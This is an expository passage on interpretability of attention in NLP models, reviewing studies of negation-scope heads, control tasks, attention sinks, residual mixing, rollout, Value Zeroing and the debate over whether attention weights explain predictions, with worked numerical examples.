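Negation scope is a labelling task with a known cue. The tagger has to mark the words that a negation affects. In "and you know not whether for good or ill", the cue is "not", and the scope takes in everything except "and". Zhao and Bethard (2020), in *How does BERT's attention change when you fine-tune?*, began with a hypothesis about attention: in some heads, words inside the scope put their largest weight on the cue, and words outside it do not. This turns each head into a classifier. If $a_{ij}$ is the weight that word $i$ puts on word $j$, and the cue is at position $c$, the head marks word $i$ as inside the scope when

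$$\arg\max_j a_{ij} = c$$

This rule also applies to words outside the scope, so it penalises heads that attend to the cue from every word, whereas a plain count of matches would reward them. The scores below were measured on a corpus of Sherlock Holmes stories, using the smaller BERT before any training on negation.

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every word is inside the scope | 34.0 | 100.0 | 50.7 |
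| Best fixed offset | 83.5 | 11.6 | 20.4 |
| Average head | 49.5 | 5.2 | 9.0 |
| Best head (layer 8, head 4) | 76.2 | 41.5 | 53.8 |

The best head beats the trivial baseline in the first row by only three points of F1, though it produces far fewer false positives. Zhao and Bethard chose and scored this head on the same sentences, but it also came first on a second corpus of product and film reviews with different annotation rules. When they fitted a regression to predict the head's weight on the cue, whether a word was inside the scope explained far more of the variation than its distance from the cue did.

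In their main argument, fine-tuning a model to label negation scope should strengthen the attention pattern if that pattern is how the model represents negation. Any fine-tuning might change attention, however, so Zhao and Bethard also trained models on a control task with the same sentences. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary a fixed label, "inside" or "outside", so that a model could succeed by memorising words and negation would not help it. They ran each kind of training ten times. BERT-base, the smaller BERT, learned both tasks, reaching 92.8 F1 on negation and 95.9% accuracy on the control. The table gives the F1 of the average head as a negation classifier.

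| Model | Before fine-tuning | After the control task | After the negation task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-base | 9.0 | 9.0 | 11.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 12.1 | 12.0 | 13.4 |
| BERT-large | 5.9 | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 9.4 | 11.5 | 13.2 |

All four models improved with negation training, which would have looked like support for the hypothesis if there had been no control task. But the heads of the large models also improved on the control task, which was to memorise arbitrary word lists. BERT-large gained slightly more from the control than from negation training. RoBERTa-large gained more from negation training, but its results varied so much between runs that the difference was not significant. Only the two base models improved significantly more with negation training than with the control. In BERT-base, the best head's score rose from 53.8 to 67.7 with negation training and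 stayed at about 53 with the control.

Zhao and Bethard suggest that the large models may represent negation in some other way. BERT-large tagged negation better than BERT-base, with an F1 of 95.1, so a tagger can label scope very well even when negation training strengthens this pattern no more than irrelevant training does.

These taggers almost certainly use context, because the same word can be inside the scope in one sentence and outside it in another. A BERT-base model trained on the control task scored only 35.4 on negation. The head scores don't show whether the labels depend on the weight that head 4 of layer 8 puts on the cue, or whether the model passes the information another way.

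### Broken grammar as a control

Heads can also match annotated words because those words often occur together. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Syntactic Probing Correctness and Robustness with Control Tasks*, test for this by breaking the grammatical relation but keeping almost the same words. They call the control "random word substitution", but the substitute is another form of the same word. In a sentence about members of a committee who "introduced legislation", they change "introduced" to "introduction". "Members" is then no longer the subject of a verb, so a head that tracks subjects should stop linking it to the changed word. A second control leaves the sentence unchanged and pairs the verb with a random unrelated word.

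Ma and colleagues took the five best heads for each of five relations and counted how often the right word was among a head's top three words. With BERT's attention weights, the heads scored 54.0% on intact sentences and 67.8% on broken ones, where the relation was absent. Ma and colleagues attribute this to memorised pairs of words, and they correct for it by ranking heads lower if they do well on the controls. The heads selected this way scored 55.0% on intact sentences and 53.4% on broken ones. The score for random pairs fell from 18.2% to 10.2%.

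The correction also made the choice of heads much more stable. Ma and colleagues divided their sentences by length, number of clauses and distance between the related words, and ranked the heads separately on each subset. The correlations between these rankings rose from between 0.22 and 0.38 without controls to between 0.75 and 0.96 with both controls. Still, BERT's corrected heads barely distinguish a real relation from a broken one. Equal scores might be reasonable, since a reader would also treat the broken sentence as a slip and guess what "introduction" was supposed to be. But that wouldn't explain why broken sentences scored higher before the correction.

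A similar control for a name tagger would be "Jordan missed the flight", where "flight" doesn't indicate that "Jordan" is a location. If the attention weight from "Jordan" to "flight" is as high here as in "The flight to Jordan leaves in two hours", the head is responding to the two words appearing together, regardless of the construction.

### Attention weights as word labels

In zero-shot sequence labelling, a model has to label words after training only on labels for whole sentences. Rei and Søgaard (2018), in *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling*, trained an LSTM to classify sentences, for instance as certain or uncertain, and then used its attention weights to label the words. A word with a high weight in an uncertain sentence should be one that makes it uncertain, such as "may". They proposed this partly to replace inspecting a few examples with a measurement.

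Like OpenTag's, their attention layer uses a sigmoid, because a sentence can contain several words of interest or none:

$$\tilde{a}_i = \sigma(\tilde{e}_i), \qquad a_i = \frac{\tilde{a}_i}{\sum_k \tilde{a}_k}$$

Here $\tilde{e}_i$ is the network's raw score for word $i$. The network uses the weights $a_i$, which sum to one, to combine the word vectors into a sentence vector. For labelling, Rei and Søgaard use $\tilde{a}_i$, which can be low for every word, and mark word $i$ as positive if $\tilde{a}_i$ exceeds 0.5.

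The method was tested on uncertain statements in biomedical papers, errors in essays by learners of English, and negative and positive phrases in tweets. The table gives word-level F1.

| Method | Uncertainty | Errors | Negative | Positive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tagger trained on word labels | 79.1 | 34.8 | 37.0 | 42.2 |
| Attention weights | 73.3 | 28.3 | 19.2 | 30.5 |
| Gradients in the same network | 16.2 | 21.7 | 16.9 | 27.9 |
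| Word and phrase frequencies | 26.6 | 24.6 | 16.5 | 21.5 |

The gradient method marks the words whose vectors would have to change most to make the sentence negative. The frequency method marks words and phrases that are common in positive sentences.

The result for uncertainty is impressive, but it has two limitations. First, a method with no attention achieves most of the agreement. F1 depends on where a method draws the line between positive and negative words, whereas mean average precision measures only whether the annotated words rank above the others. On mean average precision, attention scored 87.9 and the frequency counts 81.8. Second, Rei and Søgaard trained the weights to behave like labels. Besides rewarding correct sentence labels, they pushed the lowest weight in each sentence towards 0, and the highest towards 1 in positive sentences and 0 in negative ones. The agreement is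 therefore weak evidence about attention layers trained without these constraints.

Bujel, Yannakoudakis and Rei (2021), in *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling for Transformer-based Sentence Classifiers*, did the same task with RoBERTa. For ordinary attention heads, they scored each word by its column average, chose the best head on development data and reported its result on separate test data. They also added Rei and Søgaard's attention layer on top of RoBERTa, then tried a sharper version that squares the $\tilde{a}_i$ before normalising them. The results are mean average precision scores.

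| Method | Errors (FCE essays) | Errors (BEA 2019 essays) | Uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random scores | 34.0 | 27.0 | 14.2 |
| Best attention head | 48.0 | 40.6 | 79.8 |
| Added attention layer | 48.9 | 35.8 | 20.0 |
| Added layer, sharpened | 53.9 | 41.1 | 91.2 |

The added layer did badly on uncertainty because it gave nearly every word in a sentence the same high score. Bujel and colleagues think this happens because RoBERTa's own layers have already spread the information over all the words. The ordinary head ranks words quite well but labels them poorly, with an F1 of 24.3 on the FCE essays, against 23.2 for random scores.

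One of their examples shows a reason for this. The statement that "Th2 cells have been shown to mediate allergic diseases" expresses no uncertainty, but the selected head puts 0.67 on "shown", well above the 0.32 that Bujel and colleagues use as the cut-off for an uncertain word. In another sentence, with two real cues, it puts 0.37 on "seems" and only 0.17 on "may". They explain that the head's weights must sum to 1, so some words must receive weight even when the sentence contains no cue. The sharpened layer's scores can all be low, and it gives no word in the first sentence more than 0.01. An evaluation that includes only sentences with a cue would miss this kind of error.

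### Training a network to match annotators

Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, trains a small network, ExpNet, to predict which words people consider important. Its input comes from the last layer of a BERT text classifier, which bases its decision on the final vector of a special token at the start of the text. For each word, ExpNet receives the attention weights from that token to the word and from the word to that token, in all 12 heads. It turns these 24 numbers into a probability that the word is important.

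ExpNet's training targets are rationales, words marked as justifying the correct label. People marked them for a hate-speech dataset, and the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked them for the training sets on film-review sentiment and grammaticality. Mihaila trained ExpNet on two tasks at a time and tested it on the third. Its F1 scores were 0.473 on hate speech, 0.398 on sentiment and 0.468 on grammaticality, compared with 0.396, 0.350 and 0.356 for the best of the other explanation methods.

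Some of ExpNet's lead on grammaticality comes from how Mihaila turned the other methods' scores into labels. Those methods had to mark 15 words per sentence, which is nearly all the words in a short sentence, so most had a recall close to 1 and a precision of about 0.2. On a measure that doesn't depend on the cut-off, some gradient-based methods did slightly better than ExpNet on grammaticality and hate speech.

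Still, the transfer to a new task is evidence that attention weights carry information about which words people will pick, though not that the classifier relies on those words. Suppose a hate-speech classifier correctly labelled a post containing a slur, but did so because of a harmless word that is common in hateful posts. The annotators would have marked the slur, so ExpNet would score better for highlighting the slur than for highlighting the harmless word. Mihaila also trained ExpNet only on texts that BERT had classified correctly, which leaves out the cases where the words the classifier relies on are most likely to differ from the ones a person would pick. Mihaila accepts that the outputs are "explanations aligned with annotator reasoning patterns" and not ground truth.

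The same limit applies to every score that uses the annotation as its standard. Bujel and colleagues say that their comparison measures plausibility. With a good baseline and held-out sentences, a high score for the "Jordan" hypothesis would establish the first of the four claims about context, that a head puts weight on the cue, for a whole class of sentences instead of one. It would not establish that the label depends on the cue, because the calculation doesn't use the tagger's labels. The score is useful for deciding which heads to examine, but only an intervention shows that they affect the output, as *ObserverBench* (2026) notes when choosing heads in this way.

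## Why a large attention weight can carry little information

Suppose that, in one head, the row for "Jordan" puts 0.6 of its weight on the separator and 0.2 each on "flight" and on "Jordan" itself. On a heat map the separator looks three times as important as "flight". But a weight only scales a value vector, and value vectors differ in length. With these made-up lengths, the order changes:

| Token read | Weight | Length of value vector | Length of contribution | Share of the lengths |
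| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| separator | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 9% |
| flight | 0.2 | 2 | 0.40 | 61% |
| Jordan | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 | 30% |

The separator contributes the least even though it has the largest weight. A large weight can also carry little information for reasons outside the head, in the residual connection, the layers below, or whatever comes after the network.

### Large weights on short vectors

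This combination is common in BERT. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, cite their own earlier finding that, among frequent tokens, larger weights tend to fall on shorter vectors. They measure the length after the head's output matrix, because that matrix can shrink or stretch a value vector before it reaches the token. The contribution of token $j$ to token $i$ in one head is then

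$$\alpha_{ij} f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)W_O$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight, $W_V$ and $b_V$ produce the value vector, and $W_O$ is the output matrix.

Lengths are still only a rough guide, because contributions add as vectors. Two contributions of length 0.4 that point in opposite directions cancel completely, though both would look large on a map of lengths.

### Attention sinks

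Separators are the standard example of an attention sink, a token that receives a lot of attention whatever the input says. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that early heads in BERT favour the special token that opens the input, middle heads favour separators, and deep heads favour full stops and commas. A common way to detect sinks, according to the survey, is to look for tokens whose total incoming weight exceeds the average by some factor. One study of large language models used a factor of 1,000. A tagger needs a much lower one, because in a sentence of 21 tokens even a token that took all the weight would receive only 21 times the average.

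The best-known explanation for sinks is based on softmax, which makes the weights in a row sum to one even when no other token holds useful information. A head can put the spare weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero. The head's output is then also close to zero, so adding it through the residual connection leaves the target token's vector almost unchanged.

If this explanation is right, sinks should shrink when a row no longer has to sum to one. One way to arrange that is to add 1 to the denominator of the softmax:

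$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{1 + \sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

For three tokens that all score −3, ordinary softmax gives each a weight of 0.33, while this version gives each about 0.04. Su and colleagues report that the change reduced attention to the first token from 65% to 3.3%. Sinks also do not appear with sigmoid attention like OpenTag's.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks are useful because they slow the blending caused by repeated attention, which would otherwise make the vectors of a long text's tokens hard to tell apart. They changed a single word in the input to the language model Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and found that the effect spread much further through the other tokens when they had removed the special first token that serves as the sink. They also trained small models on texts of different lengths, and the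 models trained on very short texts developed almost no sinks.

One head in Gemma 7B attends to the first token by default, but switches sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe. In the example, the first token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest. All of this evidence comes from left-to-right models, where the first token is the only one that every position can attend to. In an encoder, every position can attend to every token, so the details may differ.

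Researchers disagree about whether sinks are inert. Su and colleagues describe a second account, in which the sinks' value vectors are non-negligible but add nearly the same vector at every position and in every input. Such a sink works like a constant, so it carries no information about the particular sentence. Correcting the attention map for vector length would not reveal this, because the constant vector can be long.

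Two other studies suggest that sinks can carry information. In *Telling BERT's Full Story*, Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020) traced the information reaching BERT's heads back to the input words. They concluded that separators store general context, so a head attending to a separator in a middle layer is collecting information from across the input. In a tagger, a head that attends to the separator could therefore pick up the cue.

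In *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025) propose that some sinks tag the tokens that attend to them. They construct a two-layer model that averages the numbers after a separator, so that 4, 7, separator, 1, 3, 5 gives 3. In the first layer, each number after the separator puts nearly all its attention weight on the separator and receives the same large mark. The second layer averages only the marked numbers. The weight on the separator therefore identifies which numbers to average, although the separator itself contains no number. A tagger could use attention to "not" in the same way, to mark the words inside the scope of the negation.

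Their evidence from a real language model, Phi-3 Medium, is weaker. Tokens that attended to the same sink in layer 3 still had similar vectors in layer 17, but that doesn't prove that later layers use the similarity. Zhang and colleagues also think that the older accounts are probably right about sinks on the first token. For a given tagger, one can at least check whether the separator's contribution is large and whether it varies from sentence to sentence. If it is small or constant, one can ignore the bright column.

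### The residual connection

A head's output may also be small compared with the target token's existing vector, which the residual connection adds to that output and the map doesn't show. Suppose this vector has length 3 in the example above, and all the vectors point the same way. The context then contributes 0.06 + 0.40 = 0.46, and "Jordan" itself contributes 0.20 + 3 = 3.20. The context accounts for 13% of the total, although it has 80% of the attention weight.

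Kobayashi and colleagues measured this share in real models. They split the vector that leaves the attention step into a part from the other tokens and a part from the token itself, and defined the context-mixing ratio as

$$r_i = \frac{\lVert \tilde{x}_{i \leftarrow \text{context}} \rVert}{\lVert \tilde{x}_{i \leftarrow \text{context}} \rVert + \lVert \tilde{x}_{i \leftarrow i} \rVert}$$

The double bars stand for length. The token's own part includes its attention to itself and the residual connection. The split is exact, because layer normalisation can be applied to each part separately once the scale of the whole vector is known. The table gives the average ratio for BERT-base on CoNLL-2003 sentences as more of the attention step is included in the calculation.

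| What the calculation includes | Context-mixing ratio |
| --- | --- |
| Attention weights | 91.7% |
| Weights and value vectors | 79.0% |
| Weights, value vectors and residual connection | 22.4% |
| All of these and layer normalisation | 18.6% |

Most of the drop comes from the residual connection. Even the highest ratio for any token in any layer was 45.8%. On Wikipedia text, the average was similar, at 18.8%, and RoBERTa-base averaged 16.2%. These models had only been pretrained, so a tagger fine-tuned on names might mix in more context.

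Hidden words took in more context than others. In the middle and deep layers of BERT-base, their ratio was between 19% and 30%, compared with 15% to 20% overall. That makes sense, since the model has to work out a hidden word from its surroundings. Rare tokens took in less context than frequent ones, with a rank correlation of −0.57 between rarity and mixing on the CoNLL sentences once special tokens were left out. Names are often rare, so an average over all tokens may overstate how much context enters a name in each layer. (The relation with rarity did not hold in the smaller versions of BERT.)

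The final vector can contain a lot of context even if the ratio is low in each layer. A later study, *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), points out that the vector on the residual connection already contains context from the layers below. As a crude calculation, if every layer kept 81.4% of a token's own material and replaced the rest, only $0.814^{12}$, or about 8%, would remain after 12 layers. This treats lengths as shares and ignores the feed-forward networks, so the 8% is not an estimate for BERT. But it shows that an average ratio of 18.6% is compatible with heavy mixing over the whole network.

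### What a position already contains

The same accumulation makes the columns of an upper-layer map hard to interpret. A weight on "and" may bring in information about "beef" or "liver" and very little about "and" itself.

Pascual and colleagues measured how quickly positions and words drift apart. They used 1,800 inputs of up to 64 tokens and a BERT-base without fine-tuning. To estimate how much each input word contributes to a head's output, they took gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in the word's vector:

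$$c_{ij} = \frac{\lVert \partial o_j / \partial e_i \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial o_j / \partial e_k \rVert}$$

Here $o_j$ is the head's output at position $j$, and $e_i$ is the vector of word $i$ at the bottom of the network.

They first checked the method inside single heads, where attention weights should be a good guide. When they took gradients with respect to the vectors entering the layer, the result correlated with the attention weights at over 0.85 in 90% of heads. The correlation was much lower for gradients with respect to the input words. It was below 0.5 for most heads after four layers, and below 0.25 for the median head in the last four layers. A last-layer map, like those Phan and colleagues drew for SleepTransformer, is therefore a poor guide to which parts of the input a head draws on.

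The direction of attention was also misleading. Heads in the early layers attended mostly to earlier tokens and heads in the later layers mostly to later ones, but the contributions of the input words were spread much more evenly. When a later head attends to a token on its right, that token's representation already contains information from the tokens to its left. The exact correlations depend on the method, and Kobayashi and colleagues object to gradients in general because gradients measure sensitivity and leave out the size of the vector.

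An LSTM mixes information from different words before attention is applied, so its states at those words can be similar. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues, 2020) measured this similarity in LSTMs trained for text classification, inference, paraphrase detection and question answering. The measure was the average cosine between each state and the mean of all the states, where 1 means that they all point the same way. It ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across datasets, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for random vectors.

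When states are similar, it matters less which of them gets the most weight. For example, with states (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give (1, 0.08), and swapping the weights gives (1, −0.08), which is nearly the same vector. This helps explain why shuffling the attention weights in models with similar states often changes their output very little.

It may also explain why these models attend so much to punctuation. If a full stop's state summarises the sentence, attending to it is a reasonable way to get information about the whole sentence. Mohankumar and colleagues compared punctuation's share of the attention with its share of the tokens, then trained a second LSTM with a penalty for similar states.

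| Dataset | Punctuation's share of tokens | Attention, ordinary LSTM | Attention, LSTM with dissimilar states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yelp reviews | 11.0% | 28.6% | 3.1% |
| Amazon reviews | 10.5% | 34.0% | 13.8% |
| Quora question pairs | 11.6% | 23.0% | 3.4% |

Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on all three datasets. This supports the idea that the ordinary LSTM attended to punctuation because of the information the hidden states there had absorbed, although the penalty could have changed the network in other ways.

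A tagger's states are probably less alike, because they have to support different labels at different words, but the problem still applies to OpenTag. When "beef" attends to "with" and "and", the LSTM states at those words already contain information about the neighbouring flavours. The bright cells may therefore reflect information about "liver" rather than about "with" or "and".

### Routes outside the map

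Context can influence a label without appearing in the target token's row of the attention map. In a transformer, information from "flight" can reach "Jordan" through "to", so a map of a single layer may show no link between "Jordan" and "flight". In an LSTM, the recurrent states carry context along the sentence without attention weights.

A CRF adds a route after the final vectors, through the neighbouring labels. Suppose that the network gives "Jordan" the same scores in "Michael Jordan" and "to Jordan", 2.0 for B-LOC and 1.5 for I-PER. For "Michael", it gives 3 to B-PER and 0 to O. For "to", it gives 0 to B-PER and 3 to O. The CRF has learned these scores for moving from one label to the next: 1 from B-PER to I-PER, −1 from B-PER to B-LOC, 0 from O to B-LOC and −5 from O to I-PER. The totals are:

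| Labels for the two words | "Michael Jordan" | "to Jordan" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B-PER, I-PER | 3 + 1.5 + 1 = **5.5** | 0 + 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 |
| B-PER, B-LOC | 3 + 2 − 1 = 4 | 0 + 2 − 1 = 1 |
| O, B-LOC | 0 + 2 + 0 = 2 | 3 + 2 + 0 = **5** |
| O, I-PER | 0 + 1.5 − 5 = −3.5 | 3 + 1.5 − 5 = −0.5 |

"Jordan" is part of a person's name in the first phrase and a location in the second. Its own scores are highest for B-LOC both times, and the tagger labels it differently only because of the label of the word before it. Even if the attention row for "Jordan" put all its weight on "Jordan" in every layer, the tagger would still be using context.

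### Correcting for vector length and for depth

Several methods add back to the map some of what the raw weights leave out. The simplest is value-norm weighting. For each pair of tokens, it multiplies $f(x_j)$ by the attention weight in each head, adds the resulting vectors over the heads, and plots the length of the sum. This lowers the plotted values in the columns of sinks with short value vectors. It still omits the residual connection, the feed-forward network and any mixing in earlier layers. Kobayashi and colleagues' extended version adds the residual connection and layer normalisation, but not the other two.

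Attention rollout deals with depth. In this method, which Kobayashi and colleagues attribute to Abnar and Zuidema, one averages the attention map $A$ with the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual connection, and then multiplies the layers together:

$$\tilde{A}_l = 0.5A_l + 0.5I, \qquad R = \tilde{A}_L \cdots \tilde{A}_2\tilde{A}_1$$

The identity matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so it stands for every token keeping its own vector. To see what the multiplication does, take "flight to Jordan" and two layers. In layer 1, "to" puts 0.8 on "flight" and 0.2 on itself, while the other two words attend only to themselves. In layer 2, "Jordan" puts 0.6 on "to" and 0.4 on itself. After averaging with the identity matrix, the row for "to" in layer 1 is (0.4, 0.6, 0) and the row for "Jordan" in layer 2 is (0, 0.3, 0.7). Rollout then gives "Jordan" the row

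$$0.3 \times (0.4,\ 0.6,\ 0) + 0.7 \times (0,\ 0,\ 1) = (0.12,\ 0.18,\ 0.70)$$

So "flight" receives 0.12, although "Jordan" gave it no weight in either layer.

Rollout ignores the length of value vectors, so a sink keeps its full weight at every step. It also ignores the feed-forward networks and assumes that attention and the residual connection always contribute equally. On the CoNLL sentences, that assumption gives an average mixing ratio of 45.8%, more than twice the 18.6% that Kobayashi and colleagues measured.

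### Value Zeroing

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* introduces a method that covers the whole layer, including the feed-forward network. To find out how much token $j$ contributes to token $i$, the researchers run the layer twice. In the second run, they set the value vector of $j$ to zero in every head and leave everything else alone. They then compare the two output vectors at $i$:

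$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos(\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}, \tilde{x}_i)$$

Here $\tilde{x}_i$ is the normal output and $\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}$ is the output without the value vector of $j$. A score of 0 means that removing this vector does not change the output's direction. Deleting token $j$ from the layer's input would be a less precise test, because it would also change the queries and keys, and therefore all the other attention weights.

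The researchers tested the method on sentences in which a single word determines the right answer. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", they hid "do" and had BERT choose between "do" and "does". The cue is the plural noun "pictures". BERT chose correctly 96% of the time before fine-tuning on the task and 99% afterwards, so it must have been using the cues. The test is therefore stronger than most comparisons with annotated words, in which a model might get the answer some other way.

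Raw attention weights did worse than random scores at picking out the cue. Value-norm weighting was much better, and Value Zeroing gave the cue the largest share across the layers. The extended version of value-norm weighting made BERT look unable to use the cue, so including more of the layer doesn't always make the map more accurate.

A further check used probes, classifiers that predicted from the hidden word's vector whether the right form was singular or plural. A sound method should find a large contribution from the cue in the layers where the probe does well. Across the layers of BERT before fine-tuning, the rank correlation between the cue's measured contribution and the probe's performance was 0.65 for Value Zeroing, 0.52 for value-norm weighting and 0.10 for raw attention.

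Value Zeroing shares a limitation with the single-layer maps. It removes a position's contribution in one layer, and in an upper layer that contribution may contain information from several words. To get scores for the whole network, the researchers combined the layers with rollout, which again requires treating contributions as shares that can be multiplied. The test also hid the target word, which forces the model to rely on context. A tagger can see "Jordan", so the scores for the context words that help label it could be much lower.

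### Words that sound the same

Speech recognition offers a closer match to the "Jordan" problem. In French, "livre" (book) and "livres" (books) sound identical, so the listener has to tell them apart by a word such as "le" or "les". In *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers*, Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) collected 1,000 recordings containing such words. Their five models had transcribed all of them correctly, even though the sound of the target word could not have determined its spelling.

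A speech model's tokens are short slices of sound, about 19 to a word in these recordings. Mohebbi and colleagues therefore set the value vectors of all the cue word's slices to zero and averaged the resulting change over the target word's slices to get a score. In XLSR-53, a 24-layer encoder that labels the slices directly, the cue word affected the target word mainly in the middle layers, especially layers 10, 12 and 15. The scores were low and uniform in the same network with random weights.

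The Whisper models gave a different result. They have an encoder for the sound and a separate decoder that writes the text one token at a time. The spoken cue contributed little to the target in the encoder, and the decoder relied mostly on the cue word it had already written. Anyone who looked only at the encoder would conclude that Whisper made little use of the cue. The same mistake is possible with a tagger that has a CRF or a second network on top.

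### Combining attention with gradients and Shapley values

None of these corrected maps refers to a particular label. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, bring in the label by multiplying each attention weight by a gradient. The gradient measures how fast the score for label $k$ would rise if the weight increased slightly. They set negative gradients to zero and average the products over all $L$ layers and $H$ heads:

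$$M_k = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} A^{lh} \circ \mathrm{ReLU}(G_k^{lh})$$

Here $A^{lh}$ is the attention map of one head, $G_k^{lh}$ contains the gradients, $\circ$ multiplies matching cells, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

This accounts for short value vectors, because a weight that scales a vector near zero has almost no effect on any score. In the opening example, suppose that the gradients for LOC are 0.05 for the separator, 1.5 for "flight" and −0.5 for "Jordan". The products are 0.03, 0.30 and 0, because the method replaces negative values with zero. The negative gradient means that attending to "Jordan" lowers the score for LOC, but the final map shows the same zero as it would if attending to "Jordan" had no effect.

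Eggen and colleagues then turn the products into token scores using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. A token's Shapley value is a weighted average, over all possible groups of other tokens, of how much the token raises the payoff when it joins the group. In the first of their three versions, a group's payoff is the sum of its entries in one row of $M_k$. A token adds its own entry to the payoff of any group it joins, so its Shapley value is just that entry.

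The method was designed for classifying whole texts or images and uses the row of the special classification token. Adapting it to a tagger would mean using the target token's row and the gradient of the target's label. That row would still refer to positions instead of input words, and would miss context that first passes through other tokens. Gradients also describe the effect of small changes, so they may not show what happens when a cue is removed entirely. Eggen and colleagues acknowledge that their Shapley values are faithful to a simplified game, and are faithful to the model only to the extent that the game resembles it.

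### Entering a vector and changing a label

Value-norm weighting, rollout and Value Zeroing all estimate context mixing, which is how much one token contributes to another token's vector. These estimates don't establish that the label depends on that contribution.

Suppose the final vector for "Jordan" has two coordinates, and the classifier chooses LOC when the first is positive and PER when it is negative. In one sentence, removing the cue changes the vector from (1, 5) to (1, 2). The cosine distance is 0.035, and the label stays LOC. In another sentence, removing the cue changes the vector from (0.1, 5) to (−0.1, 5). The distance is 0.0008, about 44 times smaller, but the label changes to PER.

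The experiments with hidden words show a gap of this kind. The researchers replaced each word in turn with an unknown token and recorded how far the probability of the correct form fell. The rank correlation between these drops and the combined Value Zeroing scores was 0.26 before fine-tuning and 0.31 afterwards. These were the highest correlations of any method they tested, while those for raw attention were −0.10 and −0.07. Still, a correlation of about 0.3 is too weak for the map to replace the hidden-word test.

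## Changing the attention weights to see whether the labels change

The most direct test of an attention map is to keep the input the same, change the attention weights and see whether the label changes. In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), researchers told a language model not to use a particular word. In the hardest cases, the model gave "Do not" about 0.6% of its attention whether or not it used the word. The researchers didn't change the attention weights, so the result can't show whether more attention to "Do not" would have helped the model avoid the word.

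How one changes the weights matters. The earlier row for "Jordan" in "flight to Jordan" uses the value vectors (2, 0) for "flight", (1, 1) for "to" and (0, 2) for "Jordan". A hypothetical classifier assigns LOC when the first number of the output is above 0.5, and PER otherwise. The examples in the table vary only the weights.

| Weights | flight | to | Jordan | First number of output | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
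| Original | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 1.42 | LOC |
| Uniform | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 | LOC |
| "flight" and "to" swapped | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.85 | LOC |
| "flight" set to zero, the rest rescaled | 0 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.27 | PER |

The label depends on "flight" receiving some weight, but someone who tried only the uniform and swapped weights would conclude that the weights don't matter.

Researchers first ran such tests at scale in 2019, on classifiers of whole texts. Most of these were LSTMs with a single attention layer, which averages the states of all the words into one vector for the classifier. The layer has no residual connection around it, so the weights fully control what the classifier receives from each state. If changing the weights has little effect even in these models, a heat map of the weights is hard to defend as an explanation.

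### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

For the first property, they compared attention with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one word is deleted. Their tasks included sentiment, news topics, diagnoses from hospital records, question answering and inference between sentences. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that appear in the same order in two rankings minus the share that appear in opposite orders. Depending on the dataset and class, the average τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 between attention and gradients, and from 0.05 to 0.44 between attention and leave-one-out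 scores. When they replaced the LSTM with a layer that processes each word separately, agreement with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. They suspect that the LSTM causes the low agreement, because each of its states can contain information from the whole text.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, disputed much of the paper but found this part convincing. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, were not convinced by it. They compared attention with five newer methods, four of them related to gradients, and compared the five with each other. They used an LSTM and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and combined DistilBERT's layers with attention rollout. The table gives the range of average τ on two sets of film reviews.

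| Model and data | Attention against the five methods | The five methods against each other |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM, IMDb | 0.20 to 0.25 | 0.56 to 0.94 |
| LSTM, SST | 0.11 to 0.14 | 0.44 to 0.97 |
| DistilBERT, IMDb | 0.13 to 0.25 | 0.07 to 0.55 |
| DistilBERT, SST | 0.05 to 0.14 | 0.04 to 0.50 |

On DistilBERT, the five methods mostly disagree with each other too. Even Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which approximate the same quantity, had a τ of only 0.04 to 0.18 across the five datasets. It makes little sense to fault attention for disagreeing with the other methods when they provide no agreed standard. On the LSTM, however, the other methods agree with each other about film reviews, and attention disagrees with them. Jain and Wallace's result is therefore still some evidence against attention in the kind of model they studied, although related methods could agree because they share a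 mistake.

Neely and colleagues also object to τ itself, because it counts the order of unimportant words. Suppose two methods rank the same word first out of five, but put the other four in opposite orders. The rankings agree on the order of four pairs of words and disagree on six, so τ is −0.2, even though a reader would see the same word highlighted in both heat maps. Finally, they object that there may be no single correct ranking to agree with.

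They recommend trying several methods and asking people whether the explanations match their intuition. That tests plausibility, so it is open to Jacovi and Goldberg's objection that people can't recognise a faithful map by eye.

### Shuffled weights and a uniform baseline

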